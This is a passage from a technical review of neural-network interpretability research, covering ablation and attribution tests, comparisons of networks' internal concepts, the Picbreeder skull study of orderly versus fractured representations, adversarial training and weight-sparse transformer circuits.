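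Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, combined attribution and ablation to check a readout that detects whether a statement is true. They told the language model Gemma 2 9B to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly, and broke its activations at layer 20 into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder. They ranked the features by how closely their decoder vectors aligned with the readout, and again by how strongly the choice between "True" and "False" depended on them according to attribution. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common. The researchers then ablated groups of 16 features:

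| Features ablated | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13% |
| High only in the readout ranking | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

Ablating 54 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 27% of the model's answers. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips were not a sign that it had broken down. Ablating features that ranked high only for the readout changed the readout's verdict most. It also flipped six times as many of the model's answers as ablating random features did, so these features had some relevance to the model. But a list of features chosen to match a readout would clearly overstate what the model relies on.

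Ablating the shared features generally pushed the model's answers towards "False". Among 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and the answers didn't become more accurate. Labelling these features "truth" could therefore be misleading, because someone might then expect their removal to make the answers less sensitive to the facts.

Ablation can miss a feature that the network relies on if another feature does the same job. If a mole classifier has two features for ragged borders and either is enough for a diagnosis of "suspicious", removing one doesn't change the diagnosis. The effects of ablating several features can also cancel out. Tiwari and colleagues found that the number of flips peaked when they ablated about 96 shared features and then fell, because features lower in the ranking pushed the answer the other way.

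Altered activations may also be unlike any the network normally produces. Grant, Han and colleagues give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). Suppose a network's activations for one class of inputs all lie within a circle of radius r. If an investigator combines the first coordinate of a point at the right edge with the second coordinate of a point at the top, the new point is √2·r from the centre, about 41% farther out than any natural activation for that class. Grant, Han and colleagues also measured shifts of this kind in real experiments with three common methods, including replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions.

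Such a shift is harmless if it doesn't affect what the later layers compute. It can mislead the investigator if it activates a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs, because the output may then change as predicted but for a different reason. For methods that learn which directions to alter, Grant and colleagues add a training term that keeps the altered activations close to natural ones. They present this as a first step rather than a full solution.

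Steering is especially vulnerable to this problem because the investigator chooses the strength. A direction that changes the output when steered may not normally affect it. At high strengths, a feature for American exceptionalism made Llama describe the United States when asked about Italy, but that doesn't mean Llama normally relies on the feature to describe countries. Lampinen and colleagues add that a strong intervention on one feature can overwhelm the others, making one of several causes look like the only one.

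Attribution doesn't change the activations, and one backward pass through the network gives the slope of the output with respect to every feature. But a slope describes only small changes. Suppose the output equals a feature's strength up to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At a strength of 3 the slope is zero, although removing the feature would lower the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients avoids this problem by averaging the slope over strengths from 0 to 3. The average is 1/3, and multiplying it by 3 gives the correct effect of 1. However, the intermediate strengths may be unnatural.

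All three tests cover only features that someone has already found. If investigators search with methods biased towards high-variance features, they can verify every feature they find and still miss part of what the network relies on.

### RSVC

The pink-square experiment of Kondapaneni and colleagues comes from a study that combines a comparison of two image networks with tests of reliance. Their method, RSVC (for "representational similarity via interpretable visual concepts"), handles one class of image at a time:

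1. Cut each photograph into 16 patches and run the patches through both networks.
2. Break each network's activation matrix A into ten concepts, so that A ≈ UW. Each row of W is a concept's direction, and each column of U lists that concept's strength in every patch.
3. Fit a sparse linear regression that predicts the first network's concept strengths from the second network's activations. The correlation between predicted and real strengths on new photographs is the concept's similarity score. Repeat in the other direction.
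4. Use integrated gradients to measure each concept's importance to its own network's decisions.
5. Replace one concept's strengths in the first network with those predicted from the second, rebuild the activations and run the rest of the first network. Compare the result with a baseline that uses strengths predicted from the first network's own activations.

The last step, the replacement test, is necessary because a low similarity score could come entirely from patches where the concept doesn't affect the decision.

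In the pink-square experiment, the square indicated common eiders in one network's training photographs but not in the other's. Both networks were ResNet-18s trained from scratch, and both classified about 34% of the test photographs correctly, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed the difference. The first network's pink-square concept had a similarity score of about zero, while its concepts for the eider's black and white plumage and for water in the background had high scores, so the method had isolated the planted difference.

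The score of zero shows only that the second network did not carry the concept in a linearly readable form. The main evidence that the first network relied on the concept is its training, which made the square useful to that network alone. The case also shows that relying on interpretable information can be a fault. "Pink square" is easier to apply than most descriptions of plumage, but a bird classifier that relies on it will fail on ordinary photographs.

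Kondapaneni and colleagues then compared four pairs of existing networks near their output:

| Pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 | 70.6% and 79.8% |
| ResNet-50 and ViT-S, a small vision transformer | 79.8% and 81.3% |
| ViT-S and ViT-L, a large one | 81.3% and 85.8% |
| DINO and MAE, two transformers with different pretraining | about 71% each, on birds |

Most concepts had similarity scores above 0.6. In every pair except DINO and MAE, some concepts were important to one network but hard to predict from the other. In the replacement test, poor predictions of unimportant concepts hardly affected the output. For important concepts, worse predictions changed the class scores more and changed the label more often.

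The researchers conclude that differences in behaviour come largely from concepts of medium similarity and medium importance, and less from concepts unique to one network. A list of exclusive features, such as a crosscoder provides, may therefore leave out most of why two networks decide differently.

One of the unusual concepts in ResNet-50 responded to hands and arms lifting a barbell. Predictions of this concept's activation from ViT-S were too high for patches that showed weight plates and too low for patches that showed people, which suggests that ViT-S has no separate feature for hands lifting weights. ChatGPT-4o, given the patches without this explanation, described the difference similarly.

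Another experiment comes closer to comparing interpretability. The researchers trained one ResNet-18 on birds and cars and another only on birds, then retrained the second network's final layer so that it could also classify cars. They looked for concepts that one network's output depended on and that the other network predicted poorly. In the network trained on both birds and cars, these included a racing stripe typical of the Shelby Mustang and features common to Mercedes cars. In the network first trained only on birds, they came from bird classes and were mostly hard to interpret, such as one loosely related to sandy textures. The sample is small, and the researchers chose which concepts to show partly by how easy they were to interpret, so the experiment can't establish which network relies on more interpretable information.

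Kondapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only image networks and that breaking activations into ten concepts loses some information. The loss differs between networks, which may explain some of the differences in similarity. Using more concepts reduces the loss but disproportionately increases the number of dissimilar concepts. They also find it hard to interpret differences between networks trained on the same or similar data, although those are the comparisons people most often want.

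### Swapping activity between networks

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, tests whether two networks rely on interchangeable information by moving activity between them. Model stitching does something similar, but it replaces all of the receiving network's activations at a layer and works in one direction. Model Alignment Search replaces only part of them and works in both:

1. Rotate each network's activation vector with its own learned matrix, Q_A or Q_B. The aim is to collect everything that affects the output in the first k coordinates.
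2. Run the two networks on different inputs, and replace the first k coordinates of Q_A h_A with those of Q_B h_B.
3. Undo A's rotation and let A continue from the new vector.
4. Check whether A now gives the output that B's input calls for. Do the same from A to B, and between two inputs to the same network.

Training adjusts the rotations to make all these swaps succeed, and the final score is the accuracy on new swaps in the worst-performing direction. Swaps within one network help keep irrelevant activity out of the first k coordinates. A stitch has no such restriction, so it can use activity that doesn't affect the sender's own output. In Grant's test, a stitch limited to two dimensions transferred behaviour almost perfectly, whereas Model Alignment Search needed about four. Model Alignment Search also needs only one rotation per network, so comparing ten networks takes 10 rotations,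 while stitching them in every direction takes 90 maps.

Grant trained small networks to read a series of 1 to 20 items and then produce the same number of response tokens. Recurrent networks that had started from different random weights could use each other's activity. A recurrent network and a transformer could not, although CKA and representational similarity analysis suggested that their activations were more alike than this failure implies. One explanation, from earlier research, is that the transformer counts the items again at every step instead of keeping a running total, so replacing its activations at one step doesn't change what it does later.

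The method can also target a single named quantity if the investigator can work out how the output should change with it. Grant did this for the number of items in networks trained on different tasks, such as rounding the number to a multiple of three. The number could be swapped between inputs to the same network, but swaps between networks trained on different tasks worked less well. In a more practical test, Grant fine-tuned language models with 1.5 billion parameters to be toxic or harmless. Swapping activity between toxic models worked better than swapping it between toxic and harmless models, but swaps between harmless models did not work significantly better than swaps between harmless and toxic ones.

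Grant cautions that the method may not remove all irrelevant activity, and most of the tasks were simple. A successful swap, like a successful stitch, doesn't show whether the information is interpretable.

### An illustrative score

A ranking needs both a measure of reliance and a measure of interpretability. The following way of combining them is an illustration invented here, not an established method. For features 1 to n,

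S = s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + … + sₙeₙ

where sᵢ is the share of the layer's causal effect on the output that passes through feature i, and eᵢ is the feature's explanation score. Any effect that the features don't account for counts as zero. An investigator could estimate the total effect by replacing the whole layer's activations with their averages and measuring how much the output changes.

Suppose identified features carry 60% of network A's effect, with explanation scores of 0.9, and 90% of network B's effect, with explanation scores of 0.7. Then A scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and B scores 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. B scores higher even though A's features are easier to interpret, because 40% of A's effect has no explanation, compared with 10% of B's.

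This result depends on how the investigator treats the remainder. If each unit of unexplained effect is worth u, A scores 0.54 + 0.4u and B scores 0.63 + 0.1u:

| Treatment of the remainder | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as 0 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Counts as 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Counts as 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Left out of the average | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The ranking reverses at u = 0.3. Setting u to zero is reasonable if an explanation score of zero means the description doesn't help, as with a correlation between predicted and real activations. But in a test with equal numbers of active and inactive texts, guessing scores 0.5, so counting the remainder as zero would treat no description as worse than a useless one. Counting it as 0.5 removes this inconsistency and puts A ahead. Leaving the remainder out is the least defensible choice, since a network could get a perfect score from one clear feature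 that carries 1% of its effect.

The shares are hard to define when features interact. Suppose a and b are both true, and a network answers "yes" only when both are. Removing either fact changes the answer, so each appears to carry 100% of the effect. If the network instead needs only one of the two, removing either one alone changes nothing, so each appears to carry none. With explanation scores of 0.9 for a and 0.5 for b, S would be 1.4 in the first case and 0 in the second.

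One remedy is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages the effect of removing a feature over every order in which the features could be removed. It gives a and b half the effect each in both cases, so S is 0.7. Calculating it exactly quickly becomes impractical, because even 20 features have more than a million combinations, but an investigator can estimate the average from a random sample of orders.

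When features push the output in opposite directions, the analyst also has to decide whether to keep the signs of their effects. If one feature raises the output by 3 and another lowers it by 2, the net change is 1, and their shares of it are 300% and −200%. Ignoring the signs gives 60% and 40%, which are easier to use as weights, but these are shares of the combined size of the two effects, 5, rather than of the network's actual change in output.

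Even well-defined shares leave out how the features combine. A mole classifier might treat a ragged border as suspicious in narrow moles but harmless in wide ones. "Ragged border" and "width" could both have explanation scores near 1, but a dermatologist who knew only those two descriptions could not predict the classifier's diagnosis.

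## Two networks with the same output and different internals

Researchers usually can't check that two networks give the same output on every possible input, because there are too many inputs. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing two networks that draw the same skull and are so small that one picture shows everything they do. In one network, a viewer can point to units for the eyes and the mouth, while most of the other's units look like a meaningless patchwork.

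### Networks that draw a single picture

Each network computes the colour of one pixel at a time. Its inputs are the pixel's horizontal position x and vertical position y, both between −1 and 1, its distance from the centre, and a constant. Its outputs are the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel of a 256 × 256 grid produces a picture that shows its outputs for all 65,536 inputs.

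A layer's activation matrix has 65,536 rows, one per pixel, so each column can also be displayed as a picture of one unit's activations. The picture shows the unit's response to every input, whereas an explanation score depends on which texts or photographs the investigator samples.

The units apply various nonlinear functions, including sine waves and the bell curve 2e^(−x²) − 1. The bell curve has the same value at x and −x (about 0.56 at both 0.5 and −0.5), so if a network uses x only through a unit like this, its whole picture is symmetric about x = 0.

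### The evolved skull and its trained copy

The original skull came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more favourites. The site then made the next generation by combining the networks that generated them, changing their weights at random and occasionally adding units or connections. Users could publish a picture for others to continue from. They didn't need a goal, so someone whose egg began to look like a teapot could start breeding teapots.

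This process gave the skull network irregular wiring, with connections that skip over layers. Kumar and colleagues first kept the wiring, replaced the weights with random ones and tried to train the network to draw the skull again, but all three attempts got stuck. They therefore converted the evolved network into an ordinary layered one:

1. Sort the units into layers, so that each unit comes after the units it depends on.
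2. Wherever a connection skips layers, add units that copy the value unchanged from one layer to the next.
3. Transfer the evolved weights, so that the layered network performs exactly the same computation.

They then trained a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull's colours using 100,000 steps of gradient descent. The two skulls look identical. Since the networks share their inputs and architecture, comparing them avoids the usual problems of matching tokens and layers.

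### What the units show

In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists to the output. Separate units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The network contains only 24 distinct patterns, and the rest of its units repeat them.

The trained network's units mostly show irregular, finely detailed patterns that don't resemble a skull. Kumar and colleagues found no symmetric encoding of the skull's two sides in any of the network's 12 layers before the output. They got similar results for a butterfly and an apple, and for networks whose units all used ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

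The small number of patterns is weaker evidence than the symmetry. Many units in the layered network only copy values past a layer, so the evolved network repeats its patterns by construction. Training from random weights does not require those units to copy values, so the trained network would probably have more distinct patterns even if all of them were orderly.

### Changing one weight at a time

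Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved skull network, one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, and another made it wink. In the evolved apple network, one weight swung the stem from side to side. In the trained skull network, changing a weight almost always distorted the picture and broke its symmetry. In the trained apple network, a weight that changed the apple's size also changed its stem.

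This is a test of reliance as well as appearance. Changing the weight from unit i to unit j by δ adds δ times unit i's picture to unit j's input. A small example shows why the results can differ so much. Suppose p and q are symmetric patterns, n is an asymmetric one, and each network's output is the sum of two units:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output | Output after raising unit 1's weight by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
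| Orderly network | p | q | p + q | 1.1p + q |
| Patchwork network | p + n | q − n | p + q | 1.1p + q + 0.1n |

The asymmetric pattern normally cancels out, so nobody can see it in the output. It appears as soon as one of the weights changes.

### Two kinds of representation

Kumar and colleagues call the evolved network's internals a unified factored representation. "Unified" means the network represents each concept once and reuses it, for example by using one description of an eye for both sides of the face. "Factored" means it keeps independent things separate, so the mouth can change without changing the eyes.

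The opposite is called a fractured entangled representation. A fractured concept is split into disconnected pieces that do the same job in different contexts, such as one mechanism for the left side of the skull and another for the right. Entangled concepts interfere with each other, so changing someone's hair colour in an image generator might also change the trees behind them.

Unified and factored units, like disentangled ones, don't necessarily make sense to people. The skull is easy to interpret because people already know the parts of a face.

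### The argument from the skull to large models

Kumar and colleagues use the skull to question what they call representational optimism, the belief that a model's internals improve along with its performance. Their argument has five steps:

1. Two networks can produce the same outputs from very different internals.
2. The evolved skull network comes close to a unified factored representation, while the trained one is fractured and entangled.
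3. Fracture and entanglement make it harder for a network to generalise, to create new things and to keep learning.
4. Conventional gradient descent, which trains a fixed architecture towards a single objective, tends to produce them.
5. Developers train large models in a similar way, so these models may have the same fault even where their answers are good.

The skull experiment is very strong evidence that two networks can produce the same output with different internals. The only gap is that Kumar and colleagues compared the pictures inside the square where training took place, and the networks might draw quite different things outside it.

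### Would other axes reveal order?

Kumar and colleagues checked in two ways whether the trained network seems disordered only because its units are the wrong axes, as with toy network B, whose units both mix two facts. They first redrew each layer along its principal components, which looked slightly more orderly but still far less orderly than the evolved network. They also varied weights along random directions, which is equivalent to choosing new axes at random and changing one weight there. The evolved network's picture still changed in meaningful ways, while the trained network's still became distorted.

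Simple algebra answers part of the question about symmetry without either check. If every axis in some coordinate system showed a symmetric pattern, the original units would be symmetric too, since they are weighted sums of those patterns. The original units are not symmetric, so no change of axes can make the whole layer symmetric. The two skull networks therefore differ by more than a rotation.

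However, some directions in the trained network could still be orderly. In the patchwork example, adding the two units gives p + q, which is symmetric, but every other direction contains some of n. A random direction would almost certainly miss the symmetric one, and principal components would generally find it only if the two units had equal variance. The trained skull network's last hidden layer probably contains such directions, because the network computes its symmetric picture from weighted sums of those units. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try every set of axes. They also didn't try a sparse autoencoder, which might have separated the orderly patterns from the ones that cancel.

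### Chosen examples and judgement by eye

The skull, butterfly and apple are among the most striking of the thousands of interesting pictures that Picbreeder users found. Kumar and colleagues also chose which weight changes to print, trying to show both networks at their best while keeping the examples representative. They published all the other changes too, so readers can check the selection. An earlier study by Joost Huizinga and colleagues found that orderly control of features such as the size of an apple was common in Picbreeder networks, so the three pictures are probably not exceptions.

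The verdict itself rests on looking at the pictures, without a numerical score or viewers who didn't know which network was which. For symmetry, a score would be easy to define. One illustrative version, which is not an established method, splits a unit's picture u into a symmetric part

s(x, y) = (u(x, y) + u(−x, y)) / 2

and a remainder, then reports the share of u's variance that s explains. A perfectly symmetric unit scores 1. If p and n have equal variance and n reverses its sign across the middle, the patchwork unit p + n scores 0.5. Whether a pattern looks like part of a face is harder to score, and would need something like the forced-choice tests that researchers have used for image classifiers.

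### The evolved network's history

The two skull networks differ in much more than the use of gradient descent. People guided the evolution of one network without a fixed target, and that network started small and grew. Symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps of its ancestry, and a face with eyes and a mouth appeared before anything that looked like a skull. Later pictures inherited the symmetry and the facial features.

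This history also gives the evolved network an advantage in the test of single weights. Picbreeder produced new pictures partly by changing weights at random, and users kept the pictures they liked. A network whose weight changes produced sensible variations was more likely to have descendants. The test therefore makes the same kind of change that the evolved network's ancestors had survived for generations, while the trained network was never trained to handle such changes.

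An older experiment suggests that gradient descent may not be the main cause of the disorder. In 2011, Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reproduce Picbreeder pictures, but with the pictures set as fixed targets instead of people guiding the search. The resulting networks had many more units and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues take this as a hint that pursuing a fixed target matters more than the choice of algorithm. The skull network shows that an orderly solution exists, but we can't tell from it which part of its history produced that order.

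In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that gradient descent can reach partly orderly solutions. They repeatedly removed units that closely resembled others in the same layer and retrained what was left. This reduced a skull network from 5,477 weights to 343, and its units became clearer and more symmetric. Three standard methods of removing weights did not have this effect. The order appeared in a skull network with 12 layers but not with 11 or 13.

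To score order, Do and colleagues changed each weight slightly and asked a vision-language model about the resulting picture. They say they counted "yes" as a sign that the picture had kept its identity, but in the prompt they print, they ask whether the picture has changed in a meaningful way. So it is unclear what a high score means, and the pictures of the units are better evidence.

Their theoretical explanation also conflicts with their own table, in which only 0.26% of solutions at the ideal size are orderly for a task with three parts. They argue that training has to find an orderly solution at that size because almost every solution is orderly.

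### Does disorder matter?

If a network already draws a perfect skull, poor internals would harm it only when it has to learn something else. Ken Stanley, one of the researchers behind the skull comparison, argues on The Jim Rutt Show (*Ken Stanley on the AI Representation Problem*) that a network without a general grasp of facial symmetry can still learn a new kind of face, but needs more resources to do so. He predicts that learning will take more and more resources as such a network learns more.

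The skull experiment doesn't test this prediction, because neither network had to learn a second picture. When the weights are changed slightly, the evolved network clearly produces more sensible variations of the skull, but this doesn't show whether it would also learn a new face faster.

### From one picture to large models

The extension to large models is the weakest part of the argument. The trained skull network learned from one picture, and nothing in that training required it to represent that skulls in general are symmetric. A language model is trained on arithmetic in many contexts, which might lead it to use one method for all of them. Kumar and colleagues accept that a network trained on many skulls might become unified, but they think it might just collect more fragments. Do and colleagues trained one network to draw the skull, butterfly and apple, and found no order in its units.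 However, three unrelated pictures are a poor test of whether many similar examples would help.

Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models consists mostly of inconsistent answers. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but answered 10 every time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace chosen numbers in a list but failed all three times to replace chosen words in a sentence. It may have failed because some of the requested changes would have made the sentence ungrammatical. Kumar and colleagues would count a failure for that reason as entanglement.

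These examples fit the hypothesis but can't settle it, because the skull example shows that identical outputs can come from orderly or disordered internals. Good answers therefore don't show that a model is orderly. Inconsistent answers are somewhat more informative, though they can also come from a lack of training on one kind of problem. Kumar and colleagues add that a model might stop making such mistakes and still be fractured, so only examining its internals could refute the claim.

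The language model trained on Othello moves is a better example because researchers have examined its internals. Simple readouts could recover the board state from its activations, but another investigation found that the model computed the board state using many narrow rules. One rule applied only when a player had just moved to square A4 and the next two squares were occupied. An investigator who scored only the readouts would consider the model highly interpretable and miss how fragmented its computation was.

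In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) find mixed evidence from newer models. They cite research showing that language models represent days of the week, colours and counts in regular geometric shapes, which suggests orderly internals. They also cite a test in which GPT-5's performance at following instructions fell by 18.3% after prompt changes that preserved meaning. They suggest that models may have unified representations of topics common in their training data and fractured representations of rare ones.

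### Training networks towards regular patterns

Sheppard and colleagues, who include two of the four researchers behind the skull comparison, tried to make gradient descent produce orderly units. They added a second network, called a unified factored organizer, which learns to compress the first network's activations. A sparse autoencoder usually describes a network that has already finished training, but the organizer influences the network during training:

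1. Take one unit's activations on all 65,536 pixels and rescale them to a fixed average and variance, so that the network can't make the task easier by shrinking them.
2. Have the organizer compress these activations into two numbers and reconstruct the unit's picture from them.
3. Train the main network to reduce the error in its output plus λ times the organizer's reconstruction error.
4. Train the organizer only on the quarter of pixels that it reconstructs best for each unit, so that it doesn't adapt to irregular patterns.

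A second version compresses a whole layer's activations at one pixel into four numbers, which is more practical for networks with many possible inputs.

Both versions could produce butterfly networks with simpler and more symmetric units than ordinary training did. The results varied with the random starting weights, and some networks drew the butterfly badly. Even the successful ones drew its small body slightly less accurately, so this comparison lacks the perfect match in outputs that made the skull comparison useful.

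Regular units are also not necessarily unified or factored. The version that compresses single units produced many redundant units, although a unified network should represent each thing once. Kumar and colleagues had warned that even the most compressed description of a skull might not separate winking from jaw movement. The organizer rewards compression, so it may produce tidy pictures without giving the network separate control over their parts.

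Sheppard and colleagues also tested whether regular activations help a network learn. They trained a two-layer transformer on half of the 9,312 possible division problems modulo 97. In this arithmetic, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. Networks often memorise their training problems long before they can solve new ones, and this delayed improvement is called grokking. The table shows how long the transformer took to reach 99% accuracy on the other half of the problems. Every run also used weight decay, a standard method that keeps shrinking the weights during training.

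| Addition to training | Median number of steps |
|---|---|
| None | 98,000 |
| Organizer with fixed random weights | 33,000 |
| Organizer trained on all activations | 41,000 |
| Organizer trained only on the best-reconstructed activations | 13,000 |

The three organizers in the table compressed a layer's attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. The fastest version, which compressed each attention weight separately across problems, needed 8,000 steps. These figures exclude the extra computing the organizer requires.

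An organizer with random weights made training about three times as fast, even though it can't have learned what regular activations look like. Part of the benefit therefore comes from forcing the activations through a narrow bottleneck. Selective training brought a further improvement, which supports the idea that regular patterns help, at least on this small task.

Sheppard and colleagues did not measure whether people found the transformer's activations easier to understand. They suggest that interpretable activations may sometimes indicate good internal organisation, but warn against treating uninterpretable activations as bad. An organizer can compress any regular pattern, including one no person would recognise.

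## Training and design choices that change interpretability

The two skull networks' histories differed in so many ways that nobody can say which difference made one of them orderly. Researchers can learn more by changing one choice in a network's training or design and comparing the result with an ordinary network. They have trained networks to resist tampering, set most weights to zero, replaced old layer designs with newer ones and divided layers into experts. Even then, the change may also affect the network's accuracy or change which parts the investigator examines, and either can shift an interpretability score.

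### Training against adversarial changes

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network fail. For example, a change too faint for a person to notice can make an image classifier label a photograph of a dog as "cat". Adversarial training makes this harder by repeatedly searching for the small change to each training image that most increases the network's error, then training the network to classify the altered image correctly.

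In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that these failures are more than random errors. Their argument, as summarised in *Ignition Phase* (2025), is that networks use features that predict the label well but are meaningless or invisible to people. In one experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs so that an ordinary classifier misclassified them, labelled each photograph with the wrong class it had been given, and trained a new network on the results. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new network classified ordinary photographs far better than chance, so the faint patterns added by the alterations carried real information about the classes. Ordinary classifiers also rely on such patterns, since altering them changes the classifiers' answers. These are real examples of the nameless pixel patterns in the mole classifiers.

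Later that year, Logan Engstrom and colleagues adjusted the pixels of one image until a network gave it nearly the same activations as a different photograph. The adjusted image came to look like that photograph if the network had been made robust through adversarial training, but usually didn't if the network was ordinary. A robust network's activations therefore correspond more closely to what people can see. In 2022 Haydn Jones and colleagues found that networks with different architectures became more alike as they became more robust, but this similarity doesn't show that they became easier to understand.

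In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), researchers used image networks to predict how brain regions respond to pictures, then searched for small changes to a picture that would shift the predicted response. With ordinary networks, imperceptible changes were enough, and changes that worked on one network didn't carry over to others. Robust networks gave steadier predictions, and the changes that affected them transferred more readily. These changes also matched the known preferences of high-level visual regions. For a region that prefers faces, for instance, a matching change would make the picture more face-like. This is evidence that robust networks rely on more interpretable information, because changing the input shifted the output in line with properties people can name. However, the output was a predicted brain response, not the network's own classification.

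In *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability*, Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar (2025) found that different classes activated largely separate subnetworks in their robust networks. Separate subnetworks are easier to study one at a time, but they could still respond to features that people can't describe.

Together, these experiments favour robust networks on both activations and reliance, but the comparison is complicated because adversarial training commonly makes a network less accurate on unaltered images. If the network stops using faint patterns that predict the class, it loses some useful information, and what remains may look clearer simply because there is less of it. A useful control would be an ordinary network with the same accuracy as the robust one, such as a smaller network or one trained for less time.

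### Setting most weights to zero

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, each neuron connects to every channel (coordinate) of the residual stream. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers with only a few connections per neuron (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero.

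They measured interpretability by the size of the models' circuits. A circuit is a set of units and connections that is enough to perform a particular task. The models had learned from Python code, so the researchers wrote 20 simple coding tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they found a small circuit as follows:

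1. Give each node an on/off switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a channel that a layer reads from or writes to in the residual stream.
2. Whenever a node is off, hold its activation at its average over the training text.
3. Train the switches to perform the task well with as few nodes as possible.
4. Count the nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes.

The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted Python code equally well. A difference in accuracy therefore doesn't explain the ratio, but part of it comes from measuring circuit size by connections instead of nodes. Two groups of ten nodes have 100 connections between them in a dense model but only ten if nine out of ten weights are zero, although both circuits have 20 nodes.

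The circuit for closing strings is small enough to describe in full. One neuron in an early layer is active on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the model, an attention head (a part that copies information between tokens) uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. That value determines whether the closing mark is double or single.

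Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and chooses two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues realised that this method should fail on long lists. One opening bracket in ten tokens gives an average of 0.1, and two give 0.2. But two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so a long nested list can have a lower average than a short flat one. The complete model did make this mistake. It also closed a flat list with two brackets when a comment before the list contained unmatched opening brackets.

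These successful predictions are the study's best evidence that the model relies on interpretable information. The long-list trick also worked on dense models of similar ability. The dense models may therefore rely on much the same average, and sparse training may only have made that average easier to find.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Increasing the share of zero weights in a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger models improve this tradeoff, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

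### When a small circuit misleads

A small circuit can perform a task in a way that the full model doesn't. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, tested this on models trained on simple stories. It measured circuit size by counting nodes instead of connections, and found smaller circuits in the sparse models on two of three tasks. On the third, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was less pronounced.

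In one task, the model reads a clause such as "when Rita" followed by an action, and has to continue with "she". The replication also tried a nonsense version, where the right continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes got more than 95% of these right, compared with about ten nodes for a similar result on the real task. The search can therefore build a circuit for a task the model presumably never learned to do.

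In another task, the model reads about two people and must give a pronoun that refers to the first. The searches for circuits used only pairs of opposite gender. A circuit can solve these by using the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's, but choosing the opposite fails when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender pairs. Of 100 searches from different starting points, 77 found a circuit that did well enough on the opposite-gender pairs, but many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on same-gender pairs. Anyone who used such a circuit to explain the model would be wrong about what the model relies on.

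The replication concludes that the search method is at fault and leaves open whether sparse training is worthwhile. It also set switched-off nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Using zero usually gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Small circuits must also predict what the full model does on new inputs, as they did for the brackets, to be reasonable evidence that the model relies on interpretable information.

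### Describing single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight to zero, without choosing a task in advance, and find the places in a large body of text where the model's predictions change most. They then prompt a language model to describe what those places have in common as a short program, such as one that detects words like "shouted".

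To test a description, they remove the weight everywhere and then restore it in selected places. Let r be the share of the lost performance that returns when they restore the weight only where the description applies, and s the share that returns when they restore it only where the description doesn't apply. The score is

min(r, 1 − s)

Suppose removing a weight raises the model's loss from 2.00 to 2.10. Restoring it after words like "shouted" lowers the loss to 2.02, so r is 0.8. Restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.09, so s is 0.1. The score is 0.8, which passes the threshold of 0.75. A description that applies to more than half of all positions fails automatically, because it is too vague to be useful.

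This test combines interpretability with reliance, since it scores a description by how well the description predicts where the output depends on the weight. The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed. To count in the stricter column, a weight's description had to score reliably high on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the description | Passed reliably on new text |
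|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two story models, which have the same architecture and training text. The sparse model leads by less than twofold on both the original text and a single new sample (17.2% against 9.0% on the new sample). Its lead is more than sixfold under the stricter test, because few of the dense model's descriptions scored reliably high across ten samples.

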